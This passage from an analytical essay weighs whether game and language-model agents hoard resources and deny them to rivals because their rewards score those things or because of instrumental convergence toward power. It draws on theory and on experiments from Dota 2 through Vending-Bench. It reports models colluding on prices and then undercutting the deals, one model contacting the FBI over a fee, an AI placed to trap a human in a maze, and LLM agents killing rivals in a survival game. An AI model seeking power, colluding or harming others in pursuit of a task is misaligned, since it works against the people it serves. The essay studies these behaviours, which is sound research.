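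Thorstad's argument that capable systems will avoid crude mistakes about their goals is weaker. He contrasts the simple agent that went on collecting useless keys with modern language models, which can explain why doing so would be foolish. When he asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster, it refused on moral grounds. His examples show that such models understand the instruction better than a simple agent could. But an answer to a hypothetical question is poor evidence of what a system will do after long training on a task that rewards gathering.

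### What random desires favour

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow grants the assumption that Thorstad rejects. Gallow supposes that we know nothing about what a superintelligent agent wants, treats its desires as random, and asks which choices this makes more likely. Like Thorstad, he distinguishes what would be valuable to have from what it is rational to pursue. For example, an agent that wants only to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible would defeat its own purpose by stopping to hoard resources.

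Gallow considers an agent for which every possible course of events has its own random degree of desirability, with no bias towards any. He proves that, in a single decision between any two acts, such an agent is as likely to prefer one as the other. This covers a choice between gathering planks and leaving them, provided no further choice depends on it. Unlike Turner and colleagues, he allows the agent to care about how things come about as well as how they end up, so it might simply prefer not to carry planks.

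Biases appear when the agent has more than two options or a series of choices. One is a bias towards acts that leave less to chance. The value of an act with a single certain outcome is one random draw, while the value of a gamble with even odds of two outcomes is the average of two draws, which tends to lie nearer the middle. If desires follow a normal distribution, the spread of the gamble's value is about 71 per cent as wide. When there are several options, the best one usually lies far from the middle, so the certain act is more often the best, and also more often the worst. The effect can be modest. In an example with three acts that leave different amounts to chance, Gallow puts the probabilities of choosing them at about 38, 33 and 29 per cent.

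Another bias favours choices that allow more choices later. If each day an agent can either take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next one, it will probably wait at first, because the first prize is unlikely to be the best in a long series. The same reasoning applies to the fork. Gallow's method also gives a three in five chance that Red goes right, if Red cares equally, in Gallow's sense, about five possible endings. Gallow also finds that agents tend to keep their current desires, since an agent that changed them would make its later choices differently.

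Gallow finds no general bias towards resources or survival. An agent with random desires may well play Russian roulette if surviving a round brings another choice and the safe option ends the game, because more of its possible plans begin with pulling the trigger. He also argues that getting rid of other agents might leave an agent with fewer choices, since other people force decisions on us, and that trying to remove them could leave a great deal to chance because the result depends on how they respond. Red would face the same uncertainty if it tried to lock Blue out of the yard and Blue fought back.

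There are two replies to Gallow, and both are especially strong for games. The first is that convergence depends on what the random desires are about. Turner found that the convergence he had proved largely disappears if reward can depend on every action the agent takes, because every goal that favours one path then has a matching goal that favours the other. But the reward in a strategy game usually depends on who won and not on the actions they took. Convergence is most likely for goals like this, which concern only results.

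The second reply uses the biases Gallow did find, towards leaving less to chance and keeping more choices open. Hoarding in a strategy game can do both, because a larger army often makes victory more certain and a player with spare resources can decide later what to build. So his results are compatible with widespread hoarding among game agents, even though he found no bias towards resources as such. But this reply depends on the structure of the game, with its unlimited uses for ore and its opponent who will attack sooner or later. A supporter of the rules reading, who thinks games are a biased sample, would say much the same.

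### When power predicts behaviour

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Christian Tarsney says he thinks Gallow and Thorstad have exposed a gap in the argument, and he tries to fill part of it. He models a series of choices and chance events that ends in one of several outcomes. At any point, an agent has more power when its plans can achieve a larger set of gambles over those outcomes. Tarsney proves that if one option makes available every gamble that another does, plus some more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the first option. If that option enlarges the set in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it. He suggests that all-purpose resources such as money, energy or computing power might do this, though he calls the connection "a bit more tenuous" than for survival or information, because no resource helps with every end.

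Gallow objected that a suitable definition of power makes its value trivial. If power means the ability to pursue one's ends without giving anything up, it is obviously worth having, but so are free birthday candles. Tarsney replies that his results imply more than a preference for free gifts. An agent that stands to gain from having more power will also give something up or take some risk to get it, as long as the sacrifice or risk is small enough. This answers the charge of triviality, but it doesn't establish how much the agent would give up or risk, which we'd need to know to predict hoarding in a game where gathering takes time.

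His negative result explains why there can't be a general answer. Suppose there are five possible outcomes. Option A lets the agent rule out one outcome of its choice, leaving an equal chance of each of the other four. Option B lets it make one outcome three times as likely as each of the others, so that the favourite has a chance of 3/7 and the rest 1/7 each. Which option gives more power depends on the agent:

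| Agent | Value of option A | Value of option B |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please (four outcomes worth 1, one worth 0) | 1 | 6/7 |
| Hard to please (one outcome worth 1, four worth 0) | 1/4 | 3/7 |

Tarsney concludes that no measure of power can both rank every pair of situations and predict which one an agent with unknown goals will prefer. Many choices in strategy games raise this problem. For example, building a large economy protects a player against many threats, while attacking early raises the chance of one particular result. We can't say which is the power-seeking move without knowing the player's goal.

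The difficulty shrinks when an agent could gain absolute power. An agent that could bring about any outcome with certainty would never do better in another position, whatever its goals, and Tarsney shows that a position close to this is nearly as attractive. Such a position may still not be worth pursuing if the agent would have to give up a lot to reach it or already has good prospects. In a world with many agents, where none can hope to dominate and trying is dangerous, he expects convergence to be relatively uninformative.

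Absolute power is attainable in every match of a conquest game, so both readings predict that agents will seek it there. Observing them do so therefore can't show which reading is correct.

Tarsney also points out that one agent's power doesn't have to come at another's expense. He imagines friends ordering a pizza, all so deferential that they would accept any topping one of them suggested, which gives each of them absolute power over the pizza. Power becomes at least partly a contest when agents want different things and won't give way. Red and Blue each want to cross a river, so their goals don't conflict in any deep sense, and with enough planks both can have all the power they need. A theory that predicts hoarding therefore doesn't automatically predict denial.

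Both sides can draw on Tarsney's work. He assumes perfectly consistent agents that maximise expected value, and he doesn't claim that the goals of real AI systems will resemble random ones, so a critic can say that the prediction about real agents is unsupported. But the incompleteness he proves is a problem mainly for people who don't know an agent's goals. In a game, the experimenter writes the reward function and can change it to find out directly which goals make gathering worthwhile.

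### What the theory predicts for game agents

These results give conditional predictions about particular games. If a resource widens the range of things an agent can bring about, and gathering it takes little time or effort, agents with many different reward functions should gather it. If rivals can interfere or compete for it, many of those agents should also limit what their rivals can do. How much an agent gathers should depend on how hard the resource is to gather and how useful it is. An agent that needs five planks and has no use for a sixth should stop at five if collecting more takes time it could spend crossing the river.

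The theory doesn't directly support the idea that agents have a standing disposition to hoard, and it implies that an agent that plays perfectly has none. Suppose that Red now earns reward only for each step it spends sitting by the gate. Any step spent collecting planks would lose it reward, so the best policy is to leave them where they are. The proofs about most reward functions don't change this, because the best policy for this reward function doesn't depend on the others, even those that would have favoured gathering.

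If a trained agent kept piling up planks anyway, the explanation would have to come from how it learned. Ngo and colleagues' prediction about training on many tasks relies on this kind of explanation. The mathematics can support part of it, because if resources help with most tasks, such training will often reinforce gathering them. But whether the habit then survives a change in the reward depends on the learning algorithm and training history, so no theorem about optimal policies can settle it.

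## Is the resource part of the score, or only useful?

The reward schemes of the best-known game agents are published, so anyone can check whether an agent was rewarded for gathering resources. These schemes vary more than the objection suggests. OpenAI rewarded its Dota 2 agent for every coin it collected, while DeepMind gave its chess program no reward for capturing a queen.

### Dota 2

Dota 2 is a game between two teams of five. Each player controls a character called a hero, and a team wins by destroying the ancient, a building in the other team's base. Weak computer-controlled units called creeps march towards each base, and heroes collect gold and experience by killing them. Gold buys equipment and experience improves abilities. OpenAI trained an agent called OpenAI Five by self-play over ten months, and it beat the world champions in April 2019.

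A match lasts about 45 minutes, or roughly 20,000 decisions, so in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) added shaping rewards for events that human players generally agree are good. They set the values once, from their own knowledge of the game, and made only minor changes afterwards.

| Event | Reward | Who gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Winning | +5 | Every hero on the team |
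| Gold gained, per unit | +0.006 | The hero |
| Gold spent, per unit, on items bought without the courier (a delivery animal) | +0.0006 | The hero |
| Experience gained, per unit | +0.002 | The hero |
| Denying a creep | +0.15 | The hero |
| Last hit (the killing blow that earns a creep's gold) | −0.16 | The hero |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | The hero |
| Dying | −1 | The hero |
| Losing the courier | −2 | Every hero on the team |
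| Change in own health, as a fraction of the maximum | 2 | The hero |
| Change in own mana (energy for spells) | 0.75 | The hero |
| Gaining the Aegis, an item that revives its holder | +5 | Every hero on the team |
| Change in the ancient's health, as a fraction of the maximum | 5 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying a tower | +2.25 to +4.5 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying a shrine | +2.25 | Every hero on the team |
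| Destroying a barracks | +6 | Every hero on the team |
| Unlocking "mega" creeps, which are much stronger | +4 | Every hero on the team |
| Being in the wrong lane, per second | −0.15 | The hero |

Players use "denying" to mean killing one of their own side's creeps before an enemy can, so that the enemy gets no gold for it. The numbers for last hits and kills are negative because both events bring so much gold and experience that Berner and colleagues reduced the total reward. A last hit is still worth about 0.4 overall.

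They then made the rewards zero-sum by subtracting the average reward of the five enemy heroes from each hero's own. Suppose a deny keeps one enemy hero from getting a last hit worth 0.4. The enemy average is then 0.08 lower, so every hero on the denying team gains 0.08, and the hero that made the deny gets another 0.15. About two thirds of that hero's 0.23 comes from the bonus for denying and the rest from the enemy's loss.

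The reward for gold was large compared with the reward for winning. At 0.006 per unit, 833 gold earns a hero as much reward as a victory. Discounting makes gold count for even more relative to a distant win. One set of runs used a time horizon of 180 seconds, so a reward three minutes away counts for about 37 per cent of its full value. A win ten minutes away is then worth about 0.18, which a hero can earn by picking up 30 gold. These figures leave out two adjustments. The developers cut the shaping rewards by 40 per cent for every ten minutes of play, and they shared part of each hero's reward among teammates.

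OpenAI Five was rewarded for gaining gold, not for having it. A hero keeps the reward when it spends or loses the gold, and spending earns a little extra. A script also decided which items to buy and in what order. OpenAI Five therefore strongly supports the view that agents gather resources because the rules reward it, but it provides very little evidence about whether an agent would hoard them.

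The designers scored gold because they thought it helped teams win. Shaping rewards don't change which policy is best if the agent earns them for moving to a more promising situation and gives them back on leaving. Berner and colleagues followed this method only loosely, and they note that its guarantee doesn't apply to their rewards. OpenAI Five won 99.4 per cent of more than 7,000 games against the public, so the shaping evidently didn't make it prefer gold to winning, though in principle it could have.

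Berner and colleagues also ran a small experiment in which only winning or losing counted, and they extended the horizon to an hour. This agent learned far more slowly but eventually beat a hand-written bot consistently. On a skill scale where random play rates 0 and the version that beat the champions rates 254, it reached 155, compared with about 100 for the bot. Its play was weaker early in the game, but it had learned to coordinate fights nearer the end.

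Gold was not part of this agent's score, but the agent probably still gathered a fair amount, because heroes lose fights without the equipment that gold buys. Nobody published the agent's gold totals. The opening minutes of Dota 2 are mostly about collecting gold from creeps, so the agent's weak start suggests that gathering was one of the behaviors the shaping rewards had been teaching.

### StarCraft II

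In StarCraft II, players use workers to mine minerals and gas, spend them on buildings and armies, and win by destroying the opponent's buildings. DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the game's top league and placed above 99.8 per cent of ranked human players. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, describes its training. AlphaStar first learned to imitate human games, then learned by reinforcement learning to win as often as possible against a large pool of other agents.

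AlphaStar's agents were rewarded for more than winning. In some games, they also earned reward for following a strategy taken from a human match, such as the order in which the player constructed buildings. They were penalized when their action probabilities differed from those of the policy that had learned by imitation. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) describes an earlier version in which some agents also aimed to build more of a particular unit.

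None of these rewards is for ore the agent mines or for ore its opponent fails to mine. But human strategies include workers and new mining bases, so a reward for copying those strategies may have indirectly encouraged expansion.

AlphaStar still gathered and denied. DeepMind reports that agents favoured risky surprise attacks early in training but later dropped these for other strategies. Some built more workers than usual for a base to strengthen their economy. This looks like hoarding, although spare workers are useful to a player who may lose some in a raid. Other agents sacrificed two Oracles, a type of flying unit, to disrupt the opponent's workers. This is clearly denial, because it slows the opponent's mining.

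AlphaStar learned its gathering habits from human games, and its training then kept the ones that helped it win, so it did not discover the value of ore from winning alone. In a simplified test on one map, Vinyals and colleagues found that a version trained without any human data reached a rating of 149, compared with 1,540 for the full method and 418 for the weakest of the game's built-in opponents.

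### Chess, shogi and Go

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, trained AlphaZero without human games. They gave it the rules and let it play itself, starting from random moves. The reward was −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw and +1 for a win, with nothing for any move before the end. From these games, a neural network learned which moves were promising and what result to expect from each position. A search through possible continuations used both to choose a move.

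Stockfish, the traditional chess program AlphaZero played against, rated a position by adding up hand-designed features, including point values for material (the pieces each side has left), the safety of the king and the arrangement of pawns. Those points are people's estimates of how much each piece helps, not a reward, since Stockfish did not learn from them. AlphaZero had to learn the equivalent from the results of games. It lost none of its 100 games against Stockfish, and a program that gave up its queen carelessly could hardly have done that.

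AlphaZero's score in chess doesn't count material, and the agent protects and captures pieces because doing so helps it win. Capturing in chess is pure denial, because the piece leaves the board and the capturing side can't use it. In shogi, or Japanese chess, the capturing player can put the piece back on the board as their own, so a capture both gains a piece and denies it to the opponent.

Go is a mixed case. Territory decides who wins, but AlphaZero's reward was +1 whether it won by half a point or by fifty. That reward gave it no incentive to take more territory than it needed to make victory certain.

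### Hide and seek

In OpenAI's hide-and-seek game, one to three hiders and one to three seekers move around a simulated space with walls, boxes and ramps. Agents can drag objects and lock them in place, and only the team that locked an object can unlock it. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) gave each hider +1 at every step when all hiders were out of sight and −1 when a seeker could see any of them. Seekers got the opposite. The only other part of the reward was a penalty of 10 for straying too far from the play area.

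Agents earned no reward for using objects. Each round lasted 240 steps, and for the first 96 the seekers could not move and nobody earned any reward. Anything the hiders did with boxes and ramps in that time could only help them earn reward later.

The hiders learned to lock the ramps in response to the seekers. After about 25 million games, the hiders learned to build shelters out of boxes. About 75 million games later, the seekers learned to push ramps up to the shelters and jump in. Within another 10 million games, the hiders were dragging the ramps to the edge of the play area and locking them there before building anything.

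Baker and colleagues expected this to be the last stage. But by 380 million games, the seekers had learned to bring a loose box to a locked ramp, use the ramp to climb onto the box and ride it to the shelter. This worked because the simulation let an agent push itself along while holding the box it stood on. In response, the hiders learned to lock all the boxes before building their shelter.

By locking the ramps, the hiders denied them to the seekers in an environment that did not score objects. They were also responding to a threat, since they learned to lock ramps only after the seekers learned to climb them. It is harder to call this hoarding, because the hiders locked the spare boxes without collecting them. In a simpler version, where agents could not lock ramps, the hiders pulled the ramp into their room and then blocked the doors, although they had no use for the ramp except to keep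 it from the seekers.

Baker and colleagues also tried making a resource part of the score. In one variant, hiders earned extra reward for being near food while hidden, and they moved their shelters to enclose it. In another, the food disappeared when eaten and reappeared elsewhere within a central square. The hiders learned to build a shelter around the whole square when its sides were a fifth as long as those of the play area. When the sides were a quarter as long, the hiders ignored the food and built a small shelter for themselves. So even when a resource was part of the score, the hiders did not gather it if doing so took too much work.

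Another variant dropped the hiding. Seekers earned 3 for each pellet of food they collected, and hiders lost the same amount. The hiders pushed the seekers into a corner while the seekers could not move, then trapped them there with boxes. The researchers had expected the hiders to wall off the food. The reward function did reward denying food, but it had no term for trapping the seekers.

### Why resources do not turn directly into victory

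In most of these games, resources don't simply turn into victory, though the objection is sometimes put as if they did. A chess player with a king and queen against a lone king gets only a draw if the opponent has no legal move and is not in check. A StarCraft player with thousands of unspent minerals and no army will lose to one who spent everything on soldiers. Good players regard a growing stockpile as a mistake, because those minerals could have been spent on units.

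Using resources well helps an agent in these games, which gives it a reason to stop gathering. An agent rewarded for the resource itself may keep gathering after it has enough to win.

StarCraft II keeps a running total called the Blizzard score, which goes up as a player mines resources and goes down when the player loses units or buildings. In *StarCraft II* (2017), the paper that introduced the game as a research environment, neither agents trained on this score nor agents trained only on the final result could beat even the easiest built-in opponent.

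In *On Reinforcement Learning for Full-length Game of StarCraft* (2018), an agent trained only on wins and losses did well against weak opponents but relatively poorly against a much stronger one. The Blizzard score did not always rise and fall with the win rate, especially at low difficulty. An agent trying to increase it could ignore a chance to attack the enemy base and miss its best opportunity to win.

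This is what the rules reading predicts, and it is the clearest case here of an agent that put a score ahead of winning. By contrast, AlphaStar's agents kept the strategy of building extra workers in a system that rewarded winning but not ore, so the workers were presumably helping them win.

### Language models that are asked to make money

Recent examples of acquisitive AI agents often come from language models, which play without training in the particular game, so the task they are set is what matters. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave models a simulated vending machine business with $500 and a daily fee of $2. The model had to find suppliers by email, order stock, set prices and collect the takings. Its score was its net worth at the end, calculated as cash plus the wholesale value of unsold goods.

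"Vending-Bench" presents its benchmark partly as a test of whether models can acquire capital, an ability that many hypothetical AI disasters require. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average net worth of $2,218 over five runs, and a person who tried the task once finished with $844. Every model had runs that went badly wrong. In one, Claude tried to contact the FBI about the daily fee, which it thought should have stopped when it closed the business.

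In its best run, Claude did something like hoarding. It kept ordering new products when it could have restocked the machine from storage, and its stockpile grew. Backlund and Petersson attribute this to mismanagement. Their scoring did not discourage it, since $100 of unsold drinks counted as much as $100 in cash.

Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page describes a newer version that removes this loophole by counting only the money balance after a simulated year. The new version also adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who want refunds. Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 ended with an average of just over $8,000 and Gemini 3 Pro with just under $5,500.

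The newer version also has an Arena mode, in which several models each run a machine at the same location. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reported an August 2026 test between Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, which could email one another under pseudonyms. The models began to coordinate their prices. GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a price floor and then undercut it. On average, Claude Opus 5 ended with the most money, $11,182.

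The only goal in Vending-Bench is to make money, so accumulating it isn't hoarding. The game is not zero-sum, since all the sellers can earn more if they all keep prices high. A seller that undercuts the others in the price war takes their customers, but it gains those sales itself, and the models will have read a great deal about how businesses behave. A higher balance shows that a model is better at business, not that it wants money more. *AutoVend* (2026) notes that final results alone reveal little about why an agent did well or badly in evaluations of this kind.

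The MACHIAVELLI benchmark, from 2023, is less clear-cut. It consists of text adventures in which a player reads a scene and chooses from a list of options. The score comes from achievements written into each story, so it rewards power only when a story makes gaining power an achievement. A story about becoming a ruler may do that, while another may reward finding a lost friend. Ngo and colleagues cite the finding that training on these scores increased power-seeking. That finding can't show how much of the increase came from stories that reward gaining power.

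### The reward functions compared

| Game and agent | What earns reward | Is the resource scored? | Zero-sum? | What the agents gathered or denied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dota 2, OpenAI Five | Winning, plus gold, experience, denies, kills and buildings | Yes | Yes, after subtracting the enemy average | Gold; reward for each deny |
| Dota 2, experiment with win or loss only | The result | No | Yes | No figures published |
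| StarCraft II, AlphaStar | Winning, plus imitation of human play | No | The result is; the imitation rewards are not | Extra workers; raids on the rival's economy |
| StarCraft II, agents trained on the Blizzard score | The running score | Yes | No | Built up score and missed chances to attack |
| Chess and shogi, AlphaZero | The result | No | Yes | Captured pieces |
| Go, AlphaZero | The result | Only as far as it decides the winner | Yes | Territory |
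| Hide and seek | Whether seekers can see a hider | No | Yes, between the teams, apart from the boundary penalty | Locked up ramps and spare boxes |
| Hide and seek, food protection | Food collected by the seekers | Yes | Yes, between the teams, apart from a boundary penalty | Trapped the seekers in a corner |
| MACHIAVELLI | Achievements in the story | Depends on the story | No, one player | More power-seeking after training on the score |
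| Vending-Bench 2 | Final money balance | Yes | No | Money; in Arena mode, agreed prices and undercut them |

The objection holds as stated for OpenAI Five, the StarCraft agents trained to maximize the Blizzard score, and Vending-Bench. Their reward or task explicitly includes the resource, so their gathering is very weak evidence for the convergence reading. The objection probably also holds for some MACHIAVELLI stories.

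The resource is not part of the score for AlphaStar, AlphaZero or the standard hide-and-seek agents. A critic can still argue that ore, pieces and ramps are useful for winning, but that is already part of the convergence reading. AlphaZero is the strongest evidence of the three for this reading, because it learned the value of material without being rewarded for it or imitating people.

Scoring only the result takes resources out of the reward function, but the reward still depends on how the rival does. In all three systems one side's loss was the other side's gain, so an agent that practiced denial, by locking away a ramp or raiding a rival's workers, still earned reward from the rival's failure.

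## Do agents deny rivals when the rival's loss earns them nothing?

In chess, StarCraft II and hide and seek, an agent could gain from denial simply because it hurt the other side. When agents are rewarded only for their own score, a rival's loss (L) earns them nothing, so λ is 0 in the formula x + λL > c. Denial then benefits an agent only if what it captures (x) is worth more than what it gives up to deny the rival (c).

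### Gathering

In Gathering, a game from DeepMind's *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017), two agents move around a grid and collect apples. Each apple gives one point to the agent that picks it up, and a new one appears in its place after a set delay. Agents can also fire a beam in a straight line, and two hits "tag" a rival, which removes it from the game for a set time. Tagging earns no points and takes none from the rival.

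Leibo and colleagues varied how long apples took to reappear and how long a tagged agent stayed out of play. Each agent had its own small neural network and learned from its own points, treating the other agent as part of the environment. After 40 million steps of training, the researchers measured aggression as the number of times an agent fired its beam, including misses, divided by the time both agents were in play.

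Agents became highly aggressive where apples were scarce or a tag kept the victim out for a long time, and less so where apples were plentiful or the victim soon returned. These differences appeared early in training and mostly lasted. When further training changed the firing rate, the rate almost always rose.

Whether Red gains by putting Blue out depends on how long Blue stays out and how fast apples appear. Suppose one apple appears every 5 steps and Red and Blue share them equally, so each gets one every 10 steps. Red gives up half an apple by spending 5 steps aiming (c = 0.5). If Blue is then out for 25 steps, Red collects 5 apples instead of 2.5 (x = 2.5), for a net gain of 2. If Blue is out for only 5 steps, x is 0.5 and Red breaks even. If apples appear faster than one agent can pick them up, Red gains nothing from Blue's absence (x = 0).

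In the experiment, when apples were very abundant, even the agents that gave the most weight to future rewards did not learn to attack. This makes it harder to argue that agents fire simply because designers gave them a beam, since they had the same beam in every version. The beam's only use was to remove a rival, and scarcity determined whether using it was worthwhile.

In Leibo and colleagues' experiments, agents with a higher discount factor (γ) attacked more readily. The researchers suggest this is because the benefit of tagging a rival comes later, through apples collected while the rival is away. An apple 25 steps in the future counts for 78 per cent of its value when γ is 0.99 and 7 per cent when γ is 0.9.

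Larger neural networks also attacked more, but a second game in the same paper suggests that they were better at learning difficult strategies, not more aggressive in general. In Wolfpack, two agents play wolves hunting a moving prey. When one of them touches it, every wolf within a certain distance is rewarded, and the reward is larger if both are there. Larger networks hunted together more often. Coordinating a hunt is harder than hunting alone, just as hitting a moving rival is harder than picking up apples.

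Agents that learned from a larger store of recent play, however, attacked less in Gathering. Leibo and colleagues explain that extra experience helps an agent dodge the beam more than it helps it aim.

The researchers also matched agents from the peaceful settings against agents from the aggressive ones and recorded the scores. Most of the settings that posed a conflict between individual and shared interests were prisoner's dilemmas, in which each side does better by attacking whatever the other does, though both would do better if neither attacked. One motive for attacking is greed, because an agent that removes a peaceful rival has the apples to itself. Another is fear, because two agents that keep tagging each other each get some time alone with the apples, while an agent that never tags back gets none. So some of the denial in Gathering may be defensive.

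The results from Gathering refute the claim that denial needs zero-sum scoring. They show nothing about hoarding, because the agents score points for apples. They also can't show that denial would be useful for other goals, because all the agents have the same goal.

### Fencing off a common resource

In Gathering, apples always come back. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) uses a larger game in which agents can destroy the supply. An apple is more likely to grow near other apples. The chance per step is 10 per cent with more than four apples close by, 1 per cent with one or two, and zero with none. If agents strip an area bare, nothing grows there until the game resets. One hit from the beam removes an agent for 25 steps, and again neither side gains or loses points directly.

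At first the agents moved at random and found plenty of apples. They got no benefit from the beam and soon learned not to use it. After about 900 games they had become so good at collecting apples that they wiped out the supply, and at the low point they gathered less than half as many as when they moved at random.

After about 1,500 games, some agents learned that when very few apples were left, tagging a rival saved those apples for themselves. Fighting then spread to situations where apples were less and less scarce. The total harvest recovered and slightly exceeded its original level, because tagged agents could not pick apples, which gave the supply time to regrow. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the tagging beam, the agents often used up the apples before the game ended.

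The payoffs suggest that agents still had a reason to fight as fighting spread, and weren't just continuing out of habit. By 3,000 games, an agent did better by tagging than by not tagging, however many others tagged. The group would have collected the most if seven agents had held back, but no agent had a reason to be one of the seven.

In another experiment, only one of twelve agents could use the beam. It learned to keep the others out of one part of the map, and it collected more apples than they did while moving less. The other agents generally stripped the rest of the map, but the agent with the beam kept a healthy supply growing inside its territory. This comes closer to hoarding than anything in Gathering, because apples left on the ground earn no points and are useful only for producing more. But it is hard to say the agent kept more than it needed, because its task had no upper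 limit.

Perolat and colleagues then gave all twelve agents the beam and put walls around regions of the map. When a region had only one entrance, and so was easier to defend, rewards became much more unequal, because the first agent to learn to keep others out could take most of the apples for a long time. When one region was also more fertile than the rest, the other agents never caught up. Learning first gave no such advantage on maps with more entrances or no walls. All the agents had the same reward function and abilities, so the shape of the map strongly affected how much they could deny one another.

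### Two agents with unrelated goals

The agents in these experiments competed for the same apples. Denial would be more general if agents with unrelated goals also gained by limiting each other. Turner and colleagues had left open whether seeking POWER, their measure of how useful a state is for many different goals, tends to weaken other agents. Harris and simonsdsuo (2022) studied this in *Instrumental convergence*, using a 31-square maze in which one agent represents a human and the other a powerful AI.

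The researchers first gave the human random rewards for the states of the maze, where a state is the positions of both agents. The human learned its best policy for those rewards in a fixed environment, before the AI had learned anything. The researchers then froze the human's policy, gave the AI unrelated random rewards, and let it learn its best response. They repeated this over many pairs of reward functions and averaged each agent's future reward to get its POWER in every state.

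They then correlated the two agents' POWER across all the states. A correlation of −1 would mean that one agent's POWER always falls in exact proportion as the other's rises, and 0 would mean no overall relationship. They did this for short-sighted and far-sighted agents, first letting the two agents share a square and then forbidding it.

| Discount rate (γ) | Agents can share a square | Agents cannot share a square |
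|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (short-sighted) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| 0.99 (far-sighted) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

All four correlations are negative, although the agents' goals were unrelated. The human generally had less POWER when the AI was somewhere with more options, such as a junction.

Barring agents from sharing a square affected the two kinds of agent differently. At a γ of 0.1, a reward two steps away counts for 1 per cent of its value, so the agents care almost entirely about their next move. When they can't share a square, standing side by side takes away options from both. In one state where the AI stood next to the human in a corridor, the human's POWER fell from 0.680 to 0.640 once they could no longer overlap. Both agents were better off apart, and this shared interest made their POWER less opposed.

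Far-sighted agents had more to gain from blocking others. One corridor in the maze is a dead end, and the AI had its highest POWER when the human was inside and the AI was close enough to trap it there. This advantage appeared fairly abruptly as γ rose past about 0.9. Trapping the human resembles Red blocking the gate of the yard. The result also fits the finding that far-sighted agents attacked more in Gathering.

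The results without contact are weaker evidence than they look. Each agent's rewards depended on where both agents were, so the AI could spoil the human's plans just by moving. Because the agents could overlap, if each agent's reward had depended only on its own square, neither could have affected the other and the correlation would have been zero. Goals that depend on the other agent's position make conflict more likely than goals such as crossing a river do.

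The corridor result is more convincing because a blocked exit would hurt the human under most goals. But high POWER doesn't show that a trained agent went there to trap anyone, and an AI with a particular goal may gain more by going elsewhere. The setup also favours the AI, which learns its best response to a human who can't adapt. The maze contains nothing to collect, so the experiment can't test hoarding.

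### Language models with no score

Unlike reinforcement learning agents, which start with no knowledge of conflict, language models are trained on a great deal of writing about it. Researchers can also put them in a game without giving them any score. Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, used a simulation modelled on Sugarscape, a 1996 program in which simple agents compete for food on a grid. Agents use 2 units of energy to move and 1 to stay put, and they die if they run out. They can share energy with nearby agents, or kill them and take their energy.

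The instructions described these rules and gave the models no goal. In the harshest test, two copies of a model started next to each other with 20 units each, on a grid with no energy source. Killing the other agent could therefore extend a model's life by about twenty steps at most. Masumori and Ikegami also ran the test with an added sentence telling the model it was a player in a simulation game. The table gives the percentage of trials in which models attacked or shared.

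| Model | Attacked | Shared | Attacked, told it was a game | Shared, told it was a game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3 | 0 | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 16.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 16.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 | 83.3 | 0 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

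These results support a weaker claim than the "genuine survival instincts" Masumori and Ikegami see in them. Every percentage is a multiple of one sixth, which suggests six trials per condition. If so, GPT-4o attacked five times out of six without the extra sentence and once out of six with it, and a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 8 per cent of the time. Five of the eight models never attacked, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, although the paper describes aggression as a trait of larger models.

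The prompt matters too, because it told the models that they could kill others for their energy. Masumori and Ikegami got similar results with milder wording, but every version still offered attack as an option. The models had no goal, so their attacks can't count as a means to one. The researchers' explanation is that human writing is full of reasoning about survival, and that models reproduce it. That would make the attacks an imitation of how people respond to scarcity, which fits neither the rules reading nor the convergence reading.

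Scarcity also predicts less about language models than about Gathering agents. *Survival at Any Cost?* (2025) compared scarce, moderate and abundant resources in another survival simulation. Some models almost never broke its ethical rules, while others broke them up to 36 times in one simulation, even when resources were abundant. *The Energy Society* (2026) cut the number of paid jobs from 12 to 6 per round. The larger models stayed active for fewer rounds on average, but the three small ones lasted to the end. That experiment measured survival and efficiency, so it doesn't show whether the agents turned on each other.

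### Diplomacy with and without a winner

A more direct test is to change the scoring and keep the board the same. In the board game Diplomacy, seven players negotiate and move military units around a map of Europe to capture supply centres. The first to hold 18 centres wins, so the game is zero-sum. Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues (2023), in *Welfare Diplomacy*, devised a version with no winner. Each year, a player earns one point for every centre it holds beyond its number of units, and the game ends after a fixed number of years. Players try to maximise their own points, and everyone can do well by keeping few units.

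Mukobi and colleagues had language models play five games per condition in both versions. The models captured centres from one another far more often in the standard game. In the new version, most models disbanded units over time, and GPT-4 earned the most shared welfare.

This is what we would expect if the agents were responding to the rules' incentives. But the new scoring stopped rewarding players for their rivals' defeat and also deducted a point a year for each unit they had, and either change could have caused a large fall in conquest. The models also received different instructions for each game, and their training data probably included writing about Diplomacy.

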